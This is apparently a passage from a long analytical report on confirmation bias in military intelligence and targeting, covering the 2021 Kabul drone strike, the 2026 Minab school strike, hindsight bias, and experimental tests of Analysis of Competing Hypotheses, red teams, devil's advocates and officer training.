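On 29 August 2021, three days after a bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, an American drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The target was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Intelligence had warned that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla, a common car in Kabul, and Ahmadi was driving one. The strike cell, in Qatar, watched him pick up colleagues, stop at places it found suspicious and load containers that probably held water. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* describes a series of assumptions that the cell made over eight hours.

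American commanders at first defended the strike, but on 17 September General Frank McKenzie, whose command had carried it out, called it "a tragic mistake", according to CBS News. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, then spent 45 days on a second inquiry and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him telling reporters that the cause was "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any one person. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling the failure an "aggregate process breakdown".

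This is the plainest official use of the term among these cases, but the finding is hard to check because Said's full report remains secret. The Intercept (2021) pointed out that he did not share the specific intelligence, and called the evidence behind such strikes "razor thin". Without that intelligence, outsiders cannot judge how suspicious Ahmadi's movements should have looked, and so whether the reading of them was biased or reasonable.

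Over eight hours, a bias too small to make any single judgment look unreasonable to the person making it would have been enough to turn a weak suspicion into a strong one. Suppose that the car and one suspicious stop justified a 5% chance that Ahmadi was the bomber, and that the cell then saw ten ordinary things, such as a man loading a container, that were equally likely whether or not he was. The chance should have stayed at 5%. If the cell treated each observation as one and a half times as likely if he was the bomber, the ten together would have multiplied the odds by about 58 and raised the chance to 75%.

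Other causes could have produced the same result. The threat was real, and Islamic State fired rockets at the airport the next day. An officer who feared a second mass killing might approve a strike at a lower probability that the target was hostile, without misjudging the evidence. Communication also failed. According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, the video showed signs of a child two minutes before the launch. A strike cell can miss such a sign because nobody notices it, nobody passes it on, or someone explains it away, and only the last is confirmation bias.

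### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, next to an Iranian naval base. In a letter of 13 July published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), a group of senators put the reported toll at no fewer than 175 people, including about 120 children. Other counts differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in July that there was still no complete list of the dead and the number of munitions that hit the school was unknown.

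A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted by Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that it was probably a human error of a kind common in war. More detailed accounts also come from the press and unnamed officials:

- In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The note went into a digital tool that had no connection to the database from which planners drew their targets.
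- Officers reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database.
- Warnings in the system marked the intelligence as out of date, and commanders ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

The senators asked for the full investigation, which Central Command, the headquarters for the region, had reportedly received in April. A defence official told CNN in July that the inquiry was continuing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN's report, adds that commanders had not ordered the fuller intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not released them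 by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). There is therefore no public official finding on what caused the strike, or on what part, if any, AI targeting aids played.

If the press accounts are right, the failure looks like belief persistence, because an old label stayed in use despite evidence against it. But a false entry can also stay in a database without anyone clinging to it. If the later reviewers never saw the 2019 note, they could not have discounted it. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), the senator asked what procedures exist for analysts to report doubts and why officials had kept revalidating the school as a military target. Answers would help distinguish the two explanations, because an analyst who saw a playground in a new image and still approved the target made a different error from one who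 was shown only the old entry.

The ignored warnings suggest haste more than bias. If one military site in fifty changed its use each year, an entry that nobody had checked for seven years would have a 13% chance of being wrong, and a list of 1,000 such entries would contain about 130 errors. Commanders who understood this and went ahead knowingly risked other people's lives, and training in how to weigh evidence would not have stopped them.

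### What hindsight does to the evidence

People who investigate a failure already know the outcome, so the signals that pointed towards it stand out. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff described a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas to a group of people. He told some of them how it had ended and asked them to estimate the probability of each possible outcome as if they did not know. They gave the outcome they had been told a markedly higher probability than people who had not been told one.

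The same effect can also influence witnesses. A supervisor on the Vincennes remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, which seemed to support the story that it was descending. Fogarty checked the recordings and found that the airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea.

Said acknowledged to reporters that he had spent weeks reviewing the Kabul data, while the strike cell had only hours with the same data. He also knew that Ahmadi was innocent. An investigator could reduce the effect of hindsight by giving the original reports, in their original order and mixed with reports from other days, to analysts who don't know the outcome. If most of them also chose to strike, the fault would lie mainly in the intelligence or the rules, but if most held back, there would be a much stronger case that bias or pressure on the day contributed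 to the error.

Hindsight is less of a problem with the Vincennes recordings, because they show the aircraft climbing while a crew member reported that it was descending. That error is clear even without knowing what the aircraft was. The warning signs in 1973 cannot be checked in the same way, because what an Egyptian build-up meant depended on how often earlier build-ups had not led to an attack.

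### The successes that nobody investigates

Inquiries study disasters, so they cannot show how often the same reasoning works. When Egypt mobilised in the spring of 1973, other officers were alarmed, but Zeira relied on the conception to say that war was unlikely. He was right, and no commission examined his reasoning. He reasoned in much the same way before the October war and was wrong.

Suppose staffs make 200 assessments, of which 180 prove right and 20 wrong. Investigators study the 20 failures and find that in 12 of them officers had kept their first view despite contrary reports. The investigators can't tell whether that habit is dangerous without knowing how often officers did the same in the 180 cases that nobody studied.

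| Successes in which officers also held on | Failure rate when they held on | Failure rate when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 180 | 12% | 8% |
| 18 of 180 | 40% | 5% |

Holding on makes little difference in the top row but multiplies the risk by eight in the bottom row, and the inquiry's evidence is the same in both. CBS News' *What links Israel's Oct. 7 and America's Pearl Harbor and 9/11 disasters?* (2026) has the same limitation in its question, because a link between three disasters may be just as common among attacks that somebody saw coming.

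Armed forces could collect the missing data by reviewing a random sample of strikes and estimates, including those that seemed to go well. But even the count of failures is unreliable, because a strike that killed civilians is recorded as a success if nobody investigates it. The head of Central Command told the Senate in May 2026 that the Iran war had produced one active investigation of civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions. The Intercept (2026) called it a fiction that Minab was the only such incident, and reported that the command had cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one.

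### When the decision was not the analysts' to make

James Wirtz, of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, has written about such post-mortems and worked on one that examined the 2002 American estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs*, he recalls that analysts saw Saddam Hussein obstructing inspectors despite great political damage to himself and concluded that he must be hiding weapons. Contrary evidence then got little serious attention. Tolcott's analysts reasoned in a closely similar way when they sometimes attributed contrary reports to deception, though in Iraq the deception was real even though there were no weapons.

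Wirtz does not think bias explains everything. His team looked for political pressure behind the weapons estimate and found none. The same agencies did come under pressure to link Saddam to Al Qaeda, and resisted it. He also thinks analysts neglected the effect of their own government's policy of sanctions and air strikes, which over years had kept Saddam from rebuilding his programmes. Robert Jervis had found a similar gap when he investigated why the CIA failed to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. Analysts expected the Shah to crush any serious protest, so when he held back they inferred that the protesters were weak. They had missed how hard Washington was pressing him not to use force.

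Sometimes the failure lies in leaders' decisions rather than in the analysis. In *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, O'Neill (2026) argues that this was true of the president's decisions at each stage of the Iran war. Whether or not he is right, an inquiry can identify political decisions as a cause only if its terms allow it to examine them. The Agranat Commission declined to judge the political responsibility of Israel's ministers, so it held only officers to account.

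## Do structured methods and appointed critics reduce bias?

Israel responded to its failure in 1973 partly by appointing officers to disagree. The United States relied more on procedure after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. As Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) recount in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, a 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques, which are fixed steps for reaching a judgment and recording the reasoning behind it. Britain made similar reforms. In several tests, the best-known technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), has seldom made people more accurate. Researchers have hardly tested appointed critics in military work.

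### How ACH works

Richards Heuer devised ACH for intelligence analysts with especially difficult problems, and Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, made it widely known. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses. People with different backgrounds should suggest every possibility before anyone judges them.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions about the enemy and things one would expect to see but has not seen.
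3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work across each row, marking whether the item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and drop items that do not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
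6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few items that decide it were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, not only the favourite.
8. Say in advance which future events would change the conclusion.

Heuer thought that most analysts pick a likely answer, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does. Working across a row of his matrix makes them ask whether a report fits the rival answer equally well. He ignored supporting evidence in the fifth step because anyone can list many facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis.

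He also warned against dropping a hypothesis merely because nothing supports it. In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Suppose analysts had put the chance of a test at 50%, and the chance that India could hide its preparations at 80%. Seeing no preparations should then have lowered their estimate of a test only to 44%.

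### When counting marks gives the wrong answer

Suppose the brigade's staff receive four reports and use ACH to decide whether the attack will come in the south or the north. The probabilities in the table are what a well-informed analyst would know, but the ACH table contains only the marks.

| Report | Chance of seeing it if the attack is southern | Chance if it is northern | Against south | Against north |
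|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts on the northern bank | 40% | 60% | − | |
| Fuel trucks driving north | 40% | 60% | − | |
| Heavy radio traffic | 80% | 80% | | |
| Engineers clearing their own mines at the southern ford | 50% | 5% | | − |

The south has two marks against it and the north has one, so the count favours the north. But the scouts and the trucks are each one and a half times as likely under a northern attack, while the mine clearing is ten times as likely under a southern one. Under Bayes' rule, a staff that began at even odds should be 82% sure of the south, and one that began 70% sure of the south should be 91% sure. Counting the mine clearing twice would only produce a tie.

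Heuer called the count a rough ranking and told analysts to make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the table. He also suggested they could write probabilities in the cells. Multiplying those probabilities down each column, and then by the starting odds, would turn ACH into Bayes' rule. The versions in common use instead score each item from −2 to +2 and add up only the negative scores.

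Mandel and colleagues give an example in which hypothesis A scores +2 on four items of evidence and −2 on a fifth, while hypothesis B scores 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. ACH favours B because it counts only the points against each hypothesis, and B has one while A has two. An item that a hypothesis strongly predicts therefore counts as zero, the same as an item on which it has no bearing. Suppose that A made each of the first four items 90% likely and B made each 50% likely, and that the fifth was 10% likely under A and 30% under B. The odds would then be about 3.5 to 1 in favour of A.

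Small differences in how people use the scale can also reverse the result. Suppose three analysts agree that five reports count mildly against A and three count more strongly against B. All three score A at −5. The first uses −2 readily and scores B at −6, which puts A ahead. The second scores B at −5, which is a tie. The third keeps −2 for extreme cases and scores B at −3, which puts B ahead.

Allowing for deception can also skew the count. Heuer sensibly advised analysts to keep the possibility of deception open until they have disproved it or searched for it systematically. But if the staff add a column for "attack in the south, with a feint in the north", none of the four reports counts against it. A hypothesis that explains every awkward report as a trick will tend to have the fewest reports against it. Bayes' rule limits this by taking into account how often the enemy feints. ACH has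 no step for that, although an analyst could list the enemy's habits as evidence.

### The first tests

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published an early test of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in January 2000. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) reported that he had found a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Cheikes and colleagues, at the MITRE Corporation, called his results mixed because ACH had helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not another.

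Their own experiment, published in a journal in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, asked 24 of the corporation's employees to judge what had caused the explosion on the USS Iowa. Half of them used ACH. Everyone read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and, after each round, divided 100 points among three possible causes. The experimenters then correlated each person's confidence in a cause with the support that person found for it in the next round. A higher correlation meant that existing beliefs had more influence on how people interpreted new evidence. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. ACH also did not significantly weaken people's attachment to the cause they had first favoured.

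People cite this experiment for a benefit that appeared only when the experimenters separated participants who had worked as intelligence analysts from those who had not.

| Participants | Correlation with ACH | Correlation without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked as analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| Had not | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

Only the difference in the bottom row was statistically significant. It depends on twelve people, whom the test treated as 108 separate observations, and the experimenters had not planned to compare the groups. ACH users also rated each item as they read it, while the others rated all 60 at the end, when they may have been justifying a conclusion. The experimenters found no sign of such justification among the experienced analysts, but the benefit had appeared among the inexperienced ones.

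ACH had one smaller but encouraging effect. When people read meaning into evidence that had no bearing on a cause, those without ACH treated it as support in 61 of 78 cases (78%), compared with 53 of 101 (52%) for those with ACH.

### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

The most informative trial randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, either to learn and use ACH or to work as they liked and learn it afterwards. Two papers report this same experiment. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) analysed their written working.

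The analysts had to say which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), how common twelve traits were in each tribe, and which traits the captive had. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that the captive belongs to the Conda, who make up 30% of the population, and 31%, 15% and 8% for the other three tribes.

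| Measure | ACH | No ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between an analyst's probability and the right one | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Named the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion depended on a few items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Correlation between ratings of each trait's usefulness and its true usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

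Only the last three differences were statistically significant. ACH made analysts much better at identifying which traits mattered and more likely to check their conclusions, but their answers were no better. The confidence interval for the average gap runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

The population shares explain much of the difficulty. An analyst who weighed all twelve traits perfectly but ignored the shares would have named the smallest tribe, because the captive's traits fit it best. ACH has no step for including such information, and few analysts in the ACH group used it.

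The experiment is a weaker test of ACH exactly as Heuer described it, because only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Another 19 combined the evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues point out that this keeps information that the rule discards. They also cite a 2007 study in which Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. The trial is still useful, because an armed force that adopts a method should care most about how its officers use it.

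### Fixing the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues found a larger improvement by correcting the analysts' probabilities after the fact. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average gap from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts then reduced it to 9 points, and averaging those of as few as three analysts gave most of the gain.

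A staff could rescale its probability estimates in a minute so that they total 100%. If an officer gives the enemy's three courses of action 70%, 40% and 30%, the total is 140%, and dividing each estimate by 1.4 gives 50%, 29% and 21%. Three officers could do this privately and average their answers before the briefing.

Accuracy improved, but from a very low level. A guess of 25% for each tribe, made without any information, would have been off by an average of 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's error even after the first correction. Copying the population shares would have given an average error of 9.5 points, almost as good as the combined judgment of all 50 analysts, although the shares alone ranked the wrong tribe first. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but it cannot correct an assumption that the whole staff shares.

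Mandel and colleagues also cite a classified prediction market in the US intelligence agencies, where analysts bet on future events. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had produced in the usual way on the same questions. This evidence is closer to real work than the tribes task, because the questions concerned real events.

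### Other versions, other participants

A British experiment published online in 2018 tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the Cabinet Office taught to UK intelligence agencies, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or order effects. The possibility that someone was lying had the most influence on how credible people found a report. The experiment had about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it could easily have missed one.

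Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a larger sample of 227 people and evidence that varied in reliability, as real reports do. People who used ACH gave no more coherent probabilities than people who used no technique. In a study published the same year, Enide Maegherman and colleagues asked 191 law students to investigate a suspect. Those who learned ACH did no better than those who had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than incriminate him, so there was little bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table.

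The standard ACH table may not be the best way to lay out the evidence. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same kind of problem as the 62 Dutch analysts and cadets. One group saw the standard table, with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows. Another saw the table with rows and columns swapped, and a third read a paragraph about each hypothesis. Most people in the first and third groups chose the answer that comes from counting only supporting evidence, but most of those with the swapped table did not. The difference between layouts was statistically significant. All three groups responded about equally well to changes in how credible the evidence was.

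The likely reason is that people in Britain read from left to right, so giving each hypothesis a row lets them finish one before starting the next. Heuer put the hypotheses in columns so that analysts would compare them item by item. The participants had an average age of 20 and 90% were women, so the result needs repeating with officers. But swapping the rows and columns is easy, and it apparently helped more than the standard layout did.

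### Why do the results disagree?

In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and concluded that the method was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues called this conclusion unwarranted because the studies were small and their results equivocal. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. ACH has more often improved the way people handle evidence than the accuracy of their conclusions.

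The comparison groups also differ. In the British trial, 14 of the 25 analysts who had not learned ACH drew a table with hypotheses in columns anyway, so the experiment partly compared the full method with their own version of it. Experienced people may also have less bias to remove. In the MITRE experiment, existing beliefs influenced how people interpreted new evidence less among the former analysts as a whole (a correlation of 0.23) than among the other participants (0.47), although this gap came entirely from the people who did not use ACH. Most of the samples are also small enough for chance to produce or hide a benefit. With 25 people in each group, a method that raised the share of right answers from 33% to 50% would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in four.

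Heuer noted that ACH tends to make analysts less confident, which is useful only if they were too confident before. A 2014 study by Mandel and Alan Barnes found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident and improved when they were made more extreme. The national security officials in Friedman's study, by contrast, were overconfident. An armed force therefore needs to know which error its officers make before it trains them in a method that lowers confidence.

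*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, raises a more basic objection, that Heuer misunderstood intelligence analysis by reducing it to psychology. On this view, analysis aims to produce knowledge, and understanding mental mistakes is not enough to do that. The results of the tribe task support this to some extent, because the analysts most needed a rule for combining evidence with population shares.

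### Is a written record reason enough?

Defenders of ACH reply that it also lets others see how the analyst reached the conclusion. Heuer called the table an audit trail and said that colleagues who disagree can use it to find exactly where they differ from the analyst. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that such techniques force analysts to spell out their reasoning and examine alternatives systematically.

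This is a good argument, and such a record is particularly useful to a staff. When interrogators discredit the prisoner who said "south", the staff can delete his row and see at once how much of the estimate rested on his report, instead of relying on someone's memory. None of the trials described here tested whether ACH makes it easier to drop a withdrawn report, though this is probably where the method could help most.

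The record is useful only if it shows how the analyst actually decided. In the British trial, 16 of the 25 people who used ACH reached a final conclusion that matched their table. In the other group, the conclusion matched the earlier working for all 16 people whose working the researchers could check. A commander who read the ACH tables would therefore have been misled about the reasoning in about a third of cases, unless he noticed the mismatch and asked about it. A shorter record might work as well, such as a list of the three or four reports that decided the estimate, with a note of what would change it.

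A still simpler method is to ask how one would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, people who did this became less inclined to dismiss evidence against their views. An intelligence officer could ask whether anyone would have called the bridging equipment in the north a feint if it had turned up in the south.

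### Does it help to appoint someone to disagree?

Officers may find it easier to doubt a colleague's theory than their own. *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* describes two laboratory experiments in which people tried to discover a hidden rule by playing cards. Some had a "kibitzer", a partner who acted as a critic and also played cards. In both experiments, having a kibitzer more than doubled the rate of discovery. The kibitzers seem to have helped by playing more informative cards, and perhaps by making people less sure of their guesses. Participants who were told to look for disconfirming cases did about as well, which suggests that people can do some of the critic's work themselves.

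Appointed critics are less effective than people who really disagree. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues compared groups whose members really disagreed with groups in which one member played devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more to stop the groups from seeking information that supported their preferred choice. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had found in 2001 that a devil's advocate could even prompt people to think of more arguments for their original view. Neither study involved military staffs, but they probably have the same problem, because if everyone knows that Major Smith has to object, they can answer the objection without asking whether it might be true.

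#### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence has for decades kept an office to challenge its own assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, described the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers criticise other departments' assessments, write papers arguing against them, and write about radical changes for the worse that nobody expects. Their papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so a middle-ranking superior cannot stop them as one stopped Lieutenant Siman-Tov's papers in 1973.

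How much an objection should change a commander's mind depends on how selectively the critic objects. Suppose the main estimate is right 90% of the time. If the critic challenges every estimate, the challenge itself carries no information, and the commander should stay at 90% unless the arguments reveal something new. If the critic objects to 60% of the wrong estimates and only 20% of the right ones, an objection should lower the commander's confidence to 75%. A unit with a duty to disagree therefore risks raising objections that carry little information. It could avoid this by attaching a probability to each objection and tracking how accurate those probabilities are.

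The public record does not establish what Israel's devil's advocate unit told commanders about Hamas before October 2023. The analyst whose warning a colonel dismissed that July worked in signals intelligence, not in the unit. If the unit objected and nobody listened, commanders should be required to answer its papers. It may instead have shared the general view of Hamas, which would show that officers whose job is to disagree can absorb the same assumption as everyone else. Israel adopted the unit without a trial, and there seems to be no published count of how often its objections proved right.

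#### Red teams

A red team is a group that challenges a plan or plays the enemy. In the American exercise Millennium Challenge in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank 16 American warships in the simulation with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the fleet, restricted what Van Riper could do and continued, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise other parts of the exercise. However, a red team cannot correct a staff's beliefs if the staff can overrule its results.

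In 2004 the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to train officers as red teamers, though it has since closed the school. Britain's Ministry of Defence has published a handbook on red teaming. But there seems to be no published trial comparing the accuracy of estimates from headquarters with and without red teams.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows why single cases cannot replace such a trial. Before the May 2011 raid, a red team reviewed the evidence that he was living in a compound in Pakistan. By published accounts, President Obama received estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there, including 95%, 80% and 60%. The red team's estimate was the lowest, at about 40%. Bin Laden was there, but that does not prove the red team wrong, because events with a 40% chance happen often. Obama reportedly said the spread left him with a coin toss. The four figures average 69%,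 so he may have given the red team's doubts more weight than they deserved.

#### Imagining that the plan has failed

Gary Klein, the critic of bias research, proposed a gentler method in 2007. In a premortem, the leader tells the staff to imagine that the plan was carried out and failed badly. Each officer writes down reasons for the failure, and the group compares lists. The brigade's officers might write that the bridges were in the north all along, or that the reserve got stuck on the single road. Because everyone starts by assuming the plan failed, nobody has to accuse the commander of being wrong.

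Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, which found that people give more reasons for an event if they imagine it has already happened. The researchers counted the reasons but did not check whether they were correct. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to judge a plan for a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did.

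Lowering confidence in a plan is an improvement only if the plan was worse than people thought. If Heuer is right that constructing a scenario makes it seem more probable, a premortem may work through the availability heuristic, by making failure easy to imagine. It would then reduce confidence in good plans as well as bad ones. The reasons officers list for the imagined failure are more useful than the change in confidence, because they can be checked. For example, officers can find out whether the reserve has only one road. Military red-team courses have taught the technique, but no trial with staffs has yet shown that it improves their plans.

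#### The Pentagon's plan of 2022

The Kabul drone strike led to the most explicit attempt to apply these ideas to targeting. General Said's review recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias in strike cells, including a red team to question the cell's assumptions as it worked. In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. One of its eleven objectives was to reduce the risk of misidentifying targets, including by addressing cognitive biases. The plan also created a centre for civilian protection and placed specialists in the commands to inform officers about the civilians around a target. A Pentagon instruction made the policy permanent in December 2023.

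In March 2025 the press reported that the Pentagon intended to close the centre and the office that ran the policy. By the time of the war on Iran, Central Command had reportedly cut nearly all of its civilian harm team. These specialists might have identified the building at Minab as a school, since their job included knowing which buildings civilians used, but this is speculation while the investigation remains secret.

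No published study seems to show whether the plan's measures against bias worked in the time they had. Researchers could test them without a war by using video that armed forces hold from past operations, some showing real fighters and some showing innocent people like Zemari Ahmadi. They could give the recordings to strike cells that do not know the outcome, place a critic in half of them, and count how many innocent people each group would have struck and how many fighters it would have let go. Both counts are equally important, because a critic who merely made everyone hesitate would reduce mistaken strikes but let more fighters go.

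## Does training reduce bias?

Training might change how each officer reads a report, even when no one is there to object. Researchers have tried training Army officers, students, risk analysts and NATO officials, usually in sessions of two hours or less. Most trained groups did better on the test that followed, but several studies had no untrained group for comparison, and none tested a staff at work.

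### The crystal ball

In the mid-1990s Cohen and colleagues gave US Army officers 90 minutes of practice in finding the assumptions behind their own assessments. The first half dealt with certainty. The instructor asked for an occasion when someone had felt completely sure, and the class put that assessment through four steps:

1. Choose an important assessment, however certain it seems.
2. Imagine that a crystal ball, which is never mistaken, shows that the assessment is wrong.
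3. Explain how it could be wrong.
4. Imagine that the crystal ball rejects this explanation too. Find another, and continue until the list seems thorough.

One battalion officer had been sure that the enemy would cross a river at a point that was shallow, close to the enemy's position and hidden by vegetation. The class found nine ways he could have been wrong. For example, the enemy might see the defenders moving there and go elsewhere, or might lack the bridging equipment to cross at all. For each possibility, the officers then decided whether to dismiss it as implausible, ask for intelligence to check it, keep a reserve behind the river in case they had missed a crossing site, or knowingly accept the risk.

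The exercise resembles the premortem, except that it questions a belief about the enemy instead of a plan. It probably helps mainly by putting all the exceptions side by side. Suppose each of the nine has a 4% chance of being true, and no two can be true together. An officer could easily dismiss any one of them, but together they leave a 36% chance that the enemy will not cross where he expects. The course had no step for adding them up. The exercise could also backfire, as Schwarz's experiment on assertiveness suggests, because an officer who struggles to think of a ninth exception may take the difficulty as a sign that he was right.

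In the second half of the course, which dealt with surprises, officers had to assume that a crystal ball had confirmed their assessment, then explain how it could be right despite evidence that contradicted it. In one example, they expected the enemy to advance by a southern route, but the enemy bombed a bridge on that route. It may have wanted to stop the defenders from bringing up reinforcements, had better bridging equipment than anyone thought, or hit the bridge by mistake.

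The officers practise explaining contrary evidence away, which looks like training in confirmation bias. To guard against that, they must then judge how believable the explanations are. If the assessment needs too many doubtful ones, they replace it with one that accounts for all the evidence that had favoured the old assessment. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the danger of skipping this step with a story about two officers on a helicopter patrol, who blame snow for the missing bunkers and evening shadows for the oddly shaped hills. They land in what they think is friendly territory, and an enemy rocket hits them.

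Bayes' rule can be used to test a staff's explanations for contrary evidence. Suppose an enemy attacking in the south would bomb the bridge 5% of the time, counting all possible reasons, and an enemy attacking in the north would bomb it 20% of the time. If a staff was 70% sure of a southern attack, the bombing should lower its confidence to 37%. A new explanation supports the southern theory only if it raises the 5%, and an officer who looks for reasons to raise that figure should look equally hard for reasons to raise the 20%.

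### What ninety minutes changed

The officers took one test before the course and another after it, both about a fictional country's invasion of an island. Each problem gave some facts and an assessment based on them. The officers rated their agreement with the assessment on a five-point scale, then read new information and rated it again. An officer scored 5 for accuracy if his rating matched that of a retired lieutenant general, and lost a point for each step away from it.

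Forty-three officers took part, but Cohen and colleagues based their results on 37. Of these, 29 took the course at Fort Lewis and eight did unrelated exercises at Fort Riley. The researchers dropped four officers who had received only the written handbook, one who arrived late, and one in the control group who rushed through the second test to reach an appointment.

| Assessment to be judged | Accuracy of trained officers | Accuracy of controls | p-value |
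|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy on the island lacks naval support and has too little air support (problem 12) | 3.73 | 2.13 | 0.039 |
| The islanders will generally support an American invasion (problem 14) | 4.32 | 3.63 | 0.026 |

These were the clearest gains among the eight problems that both groups answered, although the trained officers also did better on another problem in part of the analysis. If the course had no effect and the eight tests were independent, two or more p-values would still fall below 0.05 about 6% of the time. Each control answered only four problems on the second test, so each row of the table includes only four controls. The controls came from a different base and had served for 13 years on average, against 10 for the trained officers, so the groups may have differed before the course began.

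Accuracy here means agreement with one general, and a second expert, a major in the reserves, agreed with him only moderately. Cohen and colleagues also measured confidence, as the distance of a rating from the middle of the scale. On the problem about the islanders' loyalty, each group's accuracy and confidence scores add up to exactly 5, as they would if the general had marked "don't know". The trained officers' higher accuracy on this problem therefore only reflects their lower confidence, which was about half that of the controls. Doubt may have been the right response, because the facts gave little indication of how the islanders would receive foreign troops, but a course that only made officers hesitant would have earned the same score.

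The general had predicted before the analysis that this problem would show the benefit most clearly, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The trained officers also gave slightly better written reasons. Of their comments, 25% had no bearing on whether the assessment was right, compared with 39% of the controls' comments.

The Army's staff college used the material in an experimental class and then in a required course. Students in the class felt their expertise had grown by 20%, which shows that they liked it. Of the 29 trained officers, 26 thought it might be useful in the field. One of the two who would not use it there said that by this stage of a career "the experience factor drives one's faith in his assessment", which is close to the problem the course was meant to solve.

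### Did the officers give up their assessments too easily?

On three problems, officers who had agreed with the assessment lowered their ratings after reading the new information, while those who had disagreed barely changed theirs. Cohen and colleagues called this a disconfirmation bias, meaning that the officers gave too much weight to evidence against their first view. Tolcott's analysts had instead given too much weight to evidence that supported their first view.

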